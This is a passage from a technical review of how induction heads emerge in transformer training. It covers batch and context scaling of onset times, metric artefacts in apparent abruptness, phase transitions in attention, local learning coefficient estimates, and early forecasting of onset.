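Both exponents are near −0.5, so the number of updates is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{BC}$. Adam would produce this dependence if noise dominated and every extra token reduced the noise equally. The agreement is only suggestive, because it is based on six configurations, and the uncorrected exponents from all 35 models are −0.37 and −0.62.

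Another limitation is that the peak learning rate is constant, whereas practitioners often raise it with the batch size. If they raise it in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, and the learning rate summed over training steps determines the timing, the law's batch exponent becomes about −0.87. The number of tokens at emergence would then hardly depend on batch size.

Researchers could test the summed-rate clock directly by repeating the run with a batch size of 512, but with the 61,000-update schedule and 610-update warmup from the run with a batch size of 16. The test would take little compute because they could stop after about 1,500 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Under the summed-rate clock, induction heads should form at about update 1,000 instead of 810.

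### Critical batch size

Aoyama and colleagues argue that timing levels off because training has passed the critical batch size, and they cite the final validation loss as evidence. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose for larger batches, which leave fewer updates in a fixed token budget. They inferred the critical size from these patterns and didn't measure the gradient noise.

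At a fixed learning rate, the average SGD step doesn't depend on batch size, so a better gradient estimate needn't make induction heads form in fewer updates. Adam provides the missing link, because less noise means a smaller denominator and a larger average step. From the formula for that step, the length of the plateau should be roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{1 + B_c/B}, \qquad B_c = \sigma^2/g^2$$

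where $B_c$ acts as a critical batch size. Well below it, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 29%. Well above it, doubling has almost no effect.

The data fit this only roughly. Between batch sizes of 16 and 128, the number of updates fell by a factor of 3.3, while the formula allows at most 2.8. The wide gaps between checkpoints could account for the difference. Between 128 and 512, the number fell by 16%, or by 24% after correcting for the schedule. It would have fallen by 50% if noise still dominated. So learning-rate decay explains part of the levelling off, but noise reduction also seems to saturate.

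A batch of 128 sequences contains about 131,000 tokens, while Pythia used 2.1 million per update. If the critical batch size is similar in larger models, their batches are well above it when induction heads form. The timing should then depend mainly on peak learning rate and warmup, neither of which appears in the law.

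## How far does the apparent abruptness depend on the metric?

The choice of metric changes when induction seems to begin and how steep its rise looks, but continuous measures also show the rise, so the metric doesn't create it. The score on the vertical axis, the scale and checkpoint spacing on the horizontal axis, and a real acceleration in the training dynamics all contribute to how sudden the rise looks. A strict discontinuity exists only in a mathematical limit, and in the one theory that derives it for attention, it occurs as the amount of training data varies, not over training time.

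### All-or-nothing scores

The dispute about metrics began with "emergent abilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$.

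| Probability per token | Average tokens right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but most of the rise in exact match comes in the last step. A small test set exaggerates this, because a model at 0.5 per token would usually score exactly zero on 100 questions. Quanta Magazine describes the same effect in addition problems, where scoring the sequence of digits instead of the whole sum makes progress with model size look gradual.

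Schaeffer and colleagues' claim is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. They argue that if an ability is emergent because it is unpredictable, and a continuous metric makes it predictable, then the emergence was an illusion. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they don't object to all-or-nothing metrics as such.

### The replies

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this directly on saved checkpoints. It measures performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three measures start to improve markedly once the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, but the Brier score also improves somewhat before that point, so the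 change looks less abrupt on that metric. The results are plotted against pretraining loss rather than time, and a bend that is sharp against loss may be gradual against the number of updates.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, showed no emergence. Another objection, raised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), is that they counted a metric as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. This score is the total improvement divided by the typical step between neighbouring models. Accuracies of 5, 10, 20 and 90% score only 8.5, although most readers would call the last step a jump.

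*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample, in which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval task of a given difficulty. No choice of metric can make this ability gradual, just as none can give a small one-layer model a general induction head. The jump is between models of different depths, though, so it doesn't show how suddenly a sufficiently deep model learns the task.

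*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks within a single run in several continuous statistics, including word length, vocabulary and the divergence between word distributions. Because these measures agree, the breaks are less likely to be an artefact of any one of them, although an artefact of the time axis would affect them all. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics within single runs.

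That seems right, but continuity alone is a weak requirement, because a continuous measure can still be strongly nonlinear. Any curve that keeps rising can be made into a straight line by stretching its vertical axis unevenly, so a useful comparison needs measures whose meaning doesn't depend on the curve, such as the loss, a probability or an attention score.

### Four measures of induction

Aoyama and colleagues compared four such measures in their own models:

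- The **prefix-matching score** measures where the best head attends.
- **Logit attribution** measures how much a head directly raises the score of the right token, relative to the other tokens in the test sequence. It leaves out any effect through later layers.
- **Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the right token is the model's top prediction.
- **Mean rank** is the average position of the right token in the model's ranking of the whole vocabulary.

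In a 125-million-parameter model with a batch size of 16 and a context of 128, all four metrics changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind. Accuracy lags because it counts only the top-ranked token, so the right token can climb from rank 50,257 to rank 2 without raising it. Mean rank tends to improve too early, because most of its improvement comes when the right token leaves ranks in the tens of thousands, and the token may still be very improbable at that point.

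Each measure also gives its own version of the batch-and-context law. The last two columns show the onset each version predicts for a context of 1,024 tokens, calculated from the unrounded coefficients.

| Measure | Batch exponent | Context exponent | Updates at batch size 16 | Updates at batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.37 | −0.62 | 2,900 | 810 |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | 3,200 | 860 |
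| Mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 3,400 | 630 |
| Accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | 9,200 | 1,200 |

The two measures of individual heads agree closely. Accuracy puts the onset about three times later than prefix matching at the small batch size, but only about one and a half times later at the large one. Doubling the batch therefore cuts the time to onset by 23% when measured by prefix matching and 34% when measured by accuracy. The choice of metric also affects tests of theory. The argument that noise dominates Adam's steps suggests exponents near −0.5, which mean rank matches well but accuracy does not.

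Part of the difference may be an artefact. The run with a batch size of 512 ends after about 1,900 updates. Its accuracy curve is almost flat, which makes it look as if the model never learns the task, even though its mean rank improves abruptly. An onset fitted to such a curve is unreliable and can't fall after the end of the run. If the true onset comes later, the real batch exponent for accuracy is closer to zero than −0.59.

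All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always make a transition look sharper. Across the 60 models trained on artificial text, the final prefix-matching scores fall into fairly clear groups with and without induction heads, but accuracy changes more gradually near the boundary. Some models near the boundary have strong induction heads but low accuracy, presumably because the head's output still has to outweigh ordinary word statistics.

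### The two positions in the in-context learning score

The in-context learning score, the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, is continuous, but its size depends on the two positions. The repetition statistics that Aoyama and colleagues report for web text imply that an induction head would correctly predict about 2% of tokens near position 50 and 7% near position 500. The score reflects only the difference, about 5 percentage points. The difference would be about 1 point if the later position were token 100, and nearly 10 if it were token 1,500. If each correct copy reduces the loss by the same amount, the same induction head therefore produces a drop in the score about ten times larger when the later position is token 1,500 than when it is token 100.

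The choice of positions can also shift the apparent onset, because an induction head has fewer competing tokens to suppress early in the context. If it scores the right token 4 units above every other token, it gives that token 53% of its attention at position 50 but only 10% at position 500. Multiplying by the chances of being right gives benefits of about 1.0% and 0.7%, so the metric moves slightly in the wrong direction. At a gap of 6 units, the benefits are about 1.7% and 3.1%, and the metric clearly improves. This rough calculation treats the benefit as proportional to attention, but it shows how subtracting two losses can hide the start of the change and make the rest look more sudden. Plotting the loss at each position separately would avoid the problem.

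### The time axis

A logarithmic time axis can make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a jump. If a score rises at a constant rate over a billion tokens and is plotted from 250,000 tokens onwards, the last tenfold increase in tokens takes up 28% of the axis but contains 90% of the rise. The curve looks flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, although the score's rate of increase never changed. A bend on such a plot is therefore evidence of acceleration only if it is sharper than a constant rate would produce.

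A linear axis distorts early events differently. In a run of 300 billion tokens, a change between 1 and 3 billion occupies less than 1% of a linear axis and looks like a vertical step. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 100 million tokens, it occupies about 14%. A change that also takes 2 billion tokens but begins at 100 billion occupies only 0.25% of that logarithmic axis. The later change therefore looks abrupt on both axes, while the early one looks abrupt only on the linear axis.

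Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely abruptness can be measured. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per run, at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. Neighbouring checkpoints differ in token count by 11% just before 10 million and 100 million tokens, but by a factor of two just after. If a head forms between the checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens, they can't show whether it took 5 million tokens or nearly 100 million.

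The fitting procedure also assumes part of the curve's shape, because it always fits three straight segments for a plateau, a rise and another plateau. It would therefore put a bend in even a smoothly accelerating curve. Some earlier work used the steepest slope instead, which would date emergence later on such a curve.

Pythia's checkpoints are also too sparse to show how abruptly induction attention rises. Xu measured a roughly thirtyfold rise between updates 512 and 1,000, which could be steady exponential growth that doubles about every 100 updates, or a jump lasting a few updates. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, about 40 checkpoints fall within the phase change, enough to show that it is continuous.

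### What remains after changing the metric

The single-token toy model of Zucchet and colleagues allows the metric to be separated from the dynamics, because every internal quantity is known. The fairest candidate for measuring gradual progress is the attention gap, the difference in score between the relevant token and any other, because it is measured before the softmax. With 512 tokens, the gap has to reach about 6.2 for the relevant token to receive half of the attention.

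| Share of the plateau elapsed | Fall in the loss | Attention gap, as a share of 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 99% | 3% | 53% |

The gap shows progress long before the loss does. A researcher who could measure it would see a fifth of the distance covered when the loss had fallen by only 0.3%. But almost half of the distance is left for the last 1% of the plateau. The change therefore looks abrupt partly because the loss hides its early part, and partly because the dynamics make the rest happen quickly.

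### Is there a real discontinuity?

Under gradient flow, a finite model's weights and loss change continuously, so a true jump has to be defined another way. Physicists define a phase transition by how a system's equilibrium state depends on a control setting, such as temperature, in the limit of a very large system. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to a single attention head, with the number of training sequences, $P$, as the control setting.

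Their task is the one a previous-token head performs. Each input is a sequence of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, and the correct output at each position is the token before it, or the last token of the sequence for the first position. The model has one layer and one head, with merged keys and queries.

The theory starts from a bell-shaped prior over the weights and derives which attention patterns are most probable after $P$ sequences, without following training step by step. Averaging over all the weights that produce the same pattern $G$ gives $S(G)$, the negative logarithm of that pattern's probability up to a constant. One part of $S(G)$ is lower for small, simple patterns, and the other is lower for patterns that predict the labels. The second part matters more as $P$ grows.

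A symmetry of the task then reduces the whole attention matrix to two numbers:

$$G = \hat c_1\,\frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + \hat c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, which attends to all positions equally, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. The coefficients $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_G$ measure uniform attention and copying attention, respectively. They are order parameters, quantities that distinguish one phase from another. The most probable state is the one whose coefficients minimize $S$.

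Two textbook cost functions with one order parameter $m$ show how that valley can change. In both, $r$ falls as the amount of data grows:

$$S_2 = \frac r2 m^2 + \frac14 m^4, \qquad\qquad S_1 = \frac r2 m^2 - \frac14 m^4 + \frac16 m^6$$

$S_2$ has a **second-order transition**. While $r$ is positive, the minimum is at $m=0$. When $r$ becomes negative, the minimum moves continuously away from zero to $m=\pm\sqrt{-r}$, which is $\pm 0.1$ at $r=-0.01$ and $\pm 0.2$ at $r=-0.04$. The valley flattens before the transition, so random fluctuations grow and give advance warning of it.

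$S_1$ has a first-order transition. A separate valley forms away from zero, and at $r = 3/16$ it becomes as deep as the original one. The deepest point then jumps from 0 to about 0.87. The original valley still curves upwards at this value of $r$, so there is no comparable warning in $m$.

A **crossover** is a change that may be rapid but remains smooth even in the limit of a very large system.

### Softmax jumps where linear attention bends

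Lavie and colleagues worked through the case $L=25$, $V=5$ for both kinds of attention. With linear attention, the model at first does not use the context. A second-order transition then switches on uniform attention, which lets the model use the token frequencies in the context. By their formula, this transition occurs at about 23 training sequences, although they give about 100 when describing their experiments. The smaller figure is consistent with the ratio between their formulas for the two stages. Copying grows later, in a gradual crossover estimated at about 322 sequences.

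With softmax attention, the weights in each row have to add up to one. Uniform attention is therefore the default, and the model no longer has to learn it separately, which leaves copying as the only order parameter. The cost function has two minima, one at weak copying and one at strong copying. At about 300 sequences, the other minimum becomes the deeper one, and both the copying strength and the loss jump, as in any first-order transition.

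The softmax may explain why there are two valleys. The prior's penalty grows with the square of the attention gap. With 25 positions, gaps of 0, 1, 3 and 5 put 4%, 10%, 46% and 86% of the attention on the previous token. A slight preference for the right token therefore brings little benefit relative to its penalty, while a strong one can bring enough to outweigh it. Linear attention has no exponential between the scores and the attention, so small amounts of a useful pattern can become worthwhile first.

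The jump is exact only in the limit. In a finite model, the switch is very sharp but has a finite width, because the probability of each valley depends on its depth multiplied by a large factor, which is 750 with the experiments' settings. If one valley is deeper than another by 0.01 before this multiplication, its bottom is about 1,800 times more probable.

### Data and training time are different axes

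Each value of $P$ in this theory represents a separate model trained on a fixed dataset, not a moment in one run. In the experiments, Lavie and colleagues trained ten models for each of 14 dataset sizes, using Adam for up to 2,000 passes through the data. A model trained on 800 sequences is above the transition from its first update, but the theory doesn't predict when during training it will learn to copy.

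The plateaus in the earlier solvable models must have another cause, because those models use the population loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. They are always past any transition in $P$, yet their loss still stays flat for a long time before it drops. In pretraining, the number of updates and the amount of data grow together, so both effects could contribute in principle. But a language model has seen millions of tokens by the time its induction heads form, and nobody has shown that a shortage of data delays their formation.

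The Adam results support the theory within its own setting. For softmax attention, all the runs reached the best solution, and their copying strengths closely matched the predictions. For linear attention, the runs split into two groups with different losses, and Lavie and colleagues reported only the lower-loss group. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the theory, which is reasonable for testing a prediction about the most probable state. However, the higher-loss runs show that ordinary training can miss that state.

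They also sampled the distribution with noisy gradient descent, but started from Adam's solutions, so this isn't a fully independent check near a transition between two valleys. The dataset sizes around the softmax jump were 250, 275, 300 and 400. As with sparse checkpoints, these are too far apart to distinguish a true discontinuity from a steep continuous rise. The evidence for a discontinuity comes from the mathematics, and the experiments are consistent with it.

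Lavie and colleagues give a formula that predicts the critical amount of data for copying to emerge in softmax attention. For long sequences, this amount grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$. Their conclusion that the onset is intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities is therefore too strong as a statement about training. In addition, an order parameter that shows no early sign of the transition as the dataset grows may still change gradually during a run.

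The comparison weakens the case for using linear attention to judge how sharp transitions are in real transformers, nearly all of which use softmax. On the same task, removing the softmax turned one jump into a continuous onset and a slow crossover. Theories of linear attention may therefore get the order of the stages right but make the final step look too gradual. It is uncertain how far this applies to changes over training time, since Zhang and colleagues saw sudden drops during training both with and without softmax. The copy task also covers only half of an induction head, in one layer and with random tokens. The next case to work out is a two-layer softmax model, where the second head could make the transition sharper or more gradual.

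## Does the local learning coefficient reveal stages of development?

In small attention-only language models, turning points in the local learning coefficient line up with stages of development, including separate stages for previous-token heads and induction heads. But researchers looked for the matching changes only after drawing the stage boundaries, and ordinary attention scores show the two kinds of head forming just as well. Nobody appears to have used the coefficient to date induction heads in a large model. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It depends only on the shape of the loss around the current weights, so researchers can use it without knowing in advance what a model will learn.

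### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by volume. Take a minimum $w^*$ of the loss and a small region around it. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights in that region whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

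where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number, equal to 1 in the examples below. The table compares two losses with two weights each. It gives the share of the square between −1 and 1 where the loss is below the tolerance.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 19% |
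| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 6.2% |

The first loss is an ordinary bowl, and its low-loss region is a disc. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the disc's area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda = 1$. The second loss is zero along both axes, and its low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow slowly. The same reduction in tolerance shrinks the cross's area only about threefold, and $\lambda = 1/4$. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning that the weights can move more freely without raising the loss.

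A quadratic minimum in $d$ directions has coefficient $\lambda = d/2$. If the loss rises only as the fourth power along one of them, that direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. A direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. Steepness makes no difference, since $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both contribute 1/2. The coefficient also measures complexity, in the sense that halving an already small error takes about $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the weights.

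### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring a volume directly is hopeless with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the current ones from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

and estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big]$$

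Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how tightly it stays near $w^*$. Each sampling step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise. If $\gamma$ is negligible, a quadratic direction raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$ and so adds the required 1/2 to the estimate, while a fourth-power direction adds 1/4.

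Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the exact coefficient, and found it accurate. The true values are unknown for other networks, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than relying on any single estimate.

The sampling settings must be chosen carefully. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), $\gamma$ has to let the sampler explore the whole low-loss region without reaching neighbouring minima. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe three ways the estimation can fail: the estimate explodes, the sampling stops before it settles, or the weights move to a better minimum. Settings that work at the end of training can still fail at earlier checkpoints.

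### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues, whose paper first circulated as *The developmental landscape of in-context learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3.4 million parameters and eight heads per layer. They used a filtered subset of the Pile, tokenized with a vocabulary of 5,000 and split into contexts of 1,024 tokens. They trained the model for 50,000 updates at a constant learning rate, with 100 sequences per update, or about 5 billion tokens.

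They estimated the coefficient throughout training, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the number of updates. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or where it came closest to zero and was within a chosen tolerance. The boundaries therefore depend on the smoothing, the tolerance and the spacing of the checkpoints. Peaks and troughs are the most reliable boundaries, because the slope crosses zero there regardless of the tolerance or whether the time axis is logarithmic.

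| Stage | Updates | Tokens by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Two previous-token heads start to form, and the coefficient falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | Two induction heads form, and the in-context learning score improves |
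| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

By the end of LM1, the model's loss was within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible when predicting from the current token alone. Previous-token attention kept rising through LM4, so the development of the two halves of the induction circuit overlapped, but previous-token attention started about 2,000 updates earlier. In the solvable models of the recall task, the two attention patterns sharpen at almost the same time.

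During LM2, the second-layer heads that later become induction heads already start to read from the parts of the residual stream that the future previous-token heads write to. This agrees loosely with the order predicted by the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, in which the second-layer match grows before the previous-token link. The agreement is loose because the composition score shows only that one head reads another's output, not that it matches tokens correctly, and previous-token attention had also risen slightly by then.

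For these settings, the batch-and-context law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts a first bend in prefix matching at about 1,400 updates, but LM4 starts six times later. The small models of Olsson and colleagues also developed later than the law predicts, which their long warmup could explain. This model had no warmup and twice the learning rate of the runs the law is based on, so something else must have delayed it, perhaps its lack of MLPs or its unusual position encoding. The prefix-matching curve may also bend somewhat before LM4, but hardly early enough to close the gap.

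### The same method on linear regression

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 52,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, with four-dimensional inputs and up to eight examples per prompt. They again found five stages.

In the first 1,000 updates, the model learned to ignore the context and predict values near zero, the best guess without examples. Linear attention with tiny initial weights makes such predictions from the start, but this transformer had to learn to make them. In-context learning then developed up to update 40,000. Over the next two stages, until update 320,000, the model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on unusually large inputs. Many of the scaling weights in its normalisation layers shrank towards zero, and the local learning coefficient fell. The last stage brought no significant change.

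The loss curve clearly shows the first two of these four boundaries, so the coefficient adds the most information later in training. Curvature measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, detected only one of the four.

### One head at a time

A single local learning coefficient for the whole model can't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined the coefficient in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They sampled the weights of one head while holding the rest fixed, and they measured the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

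In the same two-layer model, the heads' curves start out similar and then separate. A clustering algorithm given only these curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions: previous-token heads, induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and heads that memorise common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that follow simple rules, such as induction, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many sequences.

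At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. That head's curve for code also peaked several thousand updates later than the other's. Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, and the resulting in-context learning scores confirmed that the heads had formed at different times. The phase change may be more gradual than the drop in a solvable model partly because several heads form one after another, each more abruptly than all of them together.

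Wang and colleagues also measured the refined coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple patterns. The coefficients for some first-layer heads fell late in training, as if these heads were losing simple sequences they had memorised. Further tests suggested that the heads had started to support second-layer heads on harder patterns, such as nested brackets. This discovery is better evidence for the method than a match with known stages, because the coefficients suggested a change that other techniques then confirmed.

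### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced, use the same kind of sampling to link heads to individual tokens. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ after a context $x$,

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\,\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\,\big]$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of $C$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. If the variations that damage the model also make $y$ less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict $y$. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

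In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated these values for all 16 heads of the same small model. This gave each token in context 16 coordinates, which they plotted using UMAP, a dimension-reduction method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. At update 900, the plot showed little separation between kinds of token. By the end of LM4, tokens that complete a repeated pair had moved to one side. Spaces and line breaks had also formed a separate group, which earlier studies of the model had missed. The broad layout was similar in four training runs with different seeds.

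These pictures can't show when the induction heads formed, because they cover only four checkpoints, chosen from stage boundaries that were already known. The separation also accounts for little of the variance. A single direction, which roughly measures how much all heads together support or oppose a token, accounts for 99% of the variance at update 900 and 95% at the end of training.

### Did the coefficient move before the behaviour?

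The local learning coefficient did reveal stages of development in the language model. It began to fall at about update 6,500, roughly 2,000 updates before the stage in which the in-context learning score improved. But previous-token attention rose over the same updates, and the composition scores changed even earlier. A turning point can also be recognised only after the curve has turned, and smoothing the curve delays this further.

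A fall in the coefficient isn't specific to induction either, so it isn't a reliable sign that induction heads are forming. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the model, which can't form a general induction head, and its coefficient still seemed to fall between updates 400 and 900.

Hoogland and colleagues took the stage boundaries from the coefficient, not from behaviour, and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Some measure will change during almost any long stretch of training, so even arbitrary boundaries could coincide with something. The researchers didn't compare their boundaries with randomly placed ones. Their case is stronger because they report finding no such changes in the last stage and because five seeds all produced the first four stages. But they worked from saved checkpoints and didn't use the coefficient to predict a transition beforehand.

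### What the estimate depends on

The theoretical coefficient ignores steepness, but the practical estimate doesn't. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, which in the notation used above is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i + \gamma}$$

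A direction contributes its full 1/2 only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. Hoogland and colleagues describe using $n\beta \approx 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$ for the two-layer model, which puts the cutoff at about 4.6. A direction with a curvature of 0.05 constrains the model but contributes only 1% of its 1/2. The curve can therefore rise simply because existing directions get steeper. Keeping the settings fixed makes checkpoints comparable, but the estimate can still differ from the theoretical quantity.

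Large models seem to have no neutral setting. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia 1B, the count of constrained directions keeps growing as the cutoff falls. Over part of the range, a cutoff 100 times lower gives a count about 16 times higher. They also found that standard sampling moves each weight by several times its own size, which is enough to change the model's predictions. When they tightened $\gamma$ enough to prevent this, the estimate contained almost no information about the loss.

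Another problem is that the local learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model in mid-training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates from training checkpoints, but they call the reason an open question.

### Larger models

Estimating the coefficient need not take much more compute than training. The original coefficient curve took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for training the model, but later runs with fewer sampling chains used only a little more compute than training. Ji and colleagues report that others have since estimated the coefficient for a reward model with 9 billion parameters and for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion, including in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, and found groups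 of tokens that follow hundreds of patterns in language, mathematics and code.

The most detailed test at scale is a study of Pythia 1B by Ji and colleagues. They first identified 26 heads and MLP blocks that the model uses to close nested brackets, by switching components off and measuring how much performance fell. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 heads and MLP blocks at all 154 public checkpoints.

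Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance (median rank correlation 0.51). But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's importance with the median over the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all components share. The count of constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient, was more specific to each component. It tracked importance fairly well outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all within it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows more important by strengthening directions that training has already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

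This is some evidence against using the coefficient to follow a known circuit as it strengthens, though it comes from one model and one artificial task. It also provides little evidence about how circuits first form, and none about induction heads, which mostly form between Pythia's checkpoints at updates 512 and 1,000. Repeating the small-model study at this scale would require a new training run with frequent checkpoints between those updates.

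### Bayesian transitions and saddle points

Both singular learning theory and the saddle-to-saddle account of linear attention describe learning as a staircase, but the steps have different causes. In Bayesian inference, the weight of evidence for a solution depends on its free energy,

$$F_n \approx n L_n + \lambda \ln n$$

and the solution with the lowest free energy dominates. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a coefficient 20 higher. With few examples the simpler solution dominates. The more accurate one takes over when $0.01\,n$ exceeds $20 \ln n$, at about 20,000 examples.

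That number is an amount of data, not a number of training updates. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, optimizer or initial weights, which set the length of a plateau in gradient flow, so it can't predict when a training run will leave a plateau. The link between the two theories is so far an analogy with some experimental support. Hoogland and colleagues cite work on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, in which both Bayesian inference and gradient descent went through sudden transitions that showed up in the estimated coefficient.

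The theories also describe different parts of the loss landscape, since gradient flow slows near saddle points but the coefficient is defined at minima. At the zero saddle of the two-weight model, the loss has curvature $s$ in one direction and $-s$ in another. If $n\beta s$ is half of $\gamma$, the formula for the estimate gives $1/6$ for the first direction and $-1/2$ for the second. The total is $-1/3$, but a true coefficient cannot be negative. When a model leaves a plateau, the estimate could therefore rise partly because there are fewer downhill directions, rather than because the model has become more complex.

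Neither theory explains why the coefficient falls in LM3 and late in the regression run. Saddle-to-saddle learning and the usual Bayesian transitions both add complexity at each step. A drop in the coefficient at constant loss would lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start.

Changing the scale of the initial weights would help distinguish the two accounts. In the saddle-point models, smaller initial weights make the plateaus longer, but the free-energy formula does not imply that the stage boundaries would move. Hoogland and colleagues used five random seeds but kept the scale fixed, so this test has yet to be done.

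## Can internal measurements forecast the onset before it shows in behaviour?

Internal measurements can forecast the onset in small models trained on artificial languages. Attention to the previous token rises before the model can copy, and Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this rise to forecast the onset in each run when about a sixth of the training before it remained. For real language models, researchers have so far shown only that certain internal measures rose before the onset in runs that had already finished. Several of those measures require knowing the mechanism that eventually forms, and others also rise in heads unrelated to induction.

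### What counts as a forecast

A measure that rises early can count as a forecast only if researchers fix the measure and its alarm threshold before the run and define the event without using the run's later history. Howe first defined emergence as the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum score, which isn't known until the run ends. A late outlier in one Pythia model spoiled that definition, so Howe switched to absolute thresholds.

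The *lead time* is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of runs in which the alarm goes off but the capability never appears. Both measures are necessary, because a rule that sounds the alarm at the first update of every run has the longest possible lead time but is useless. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the capability never appears, and public collections of checkpoints rarely include any.

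### Measures built from the finished mechanism

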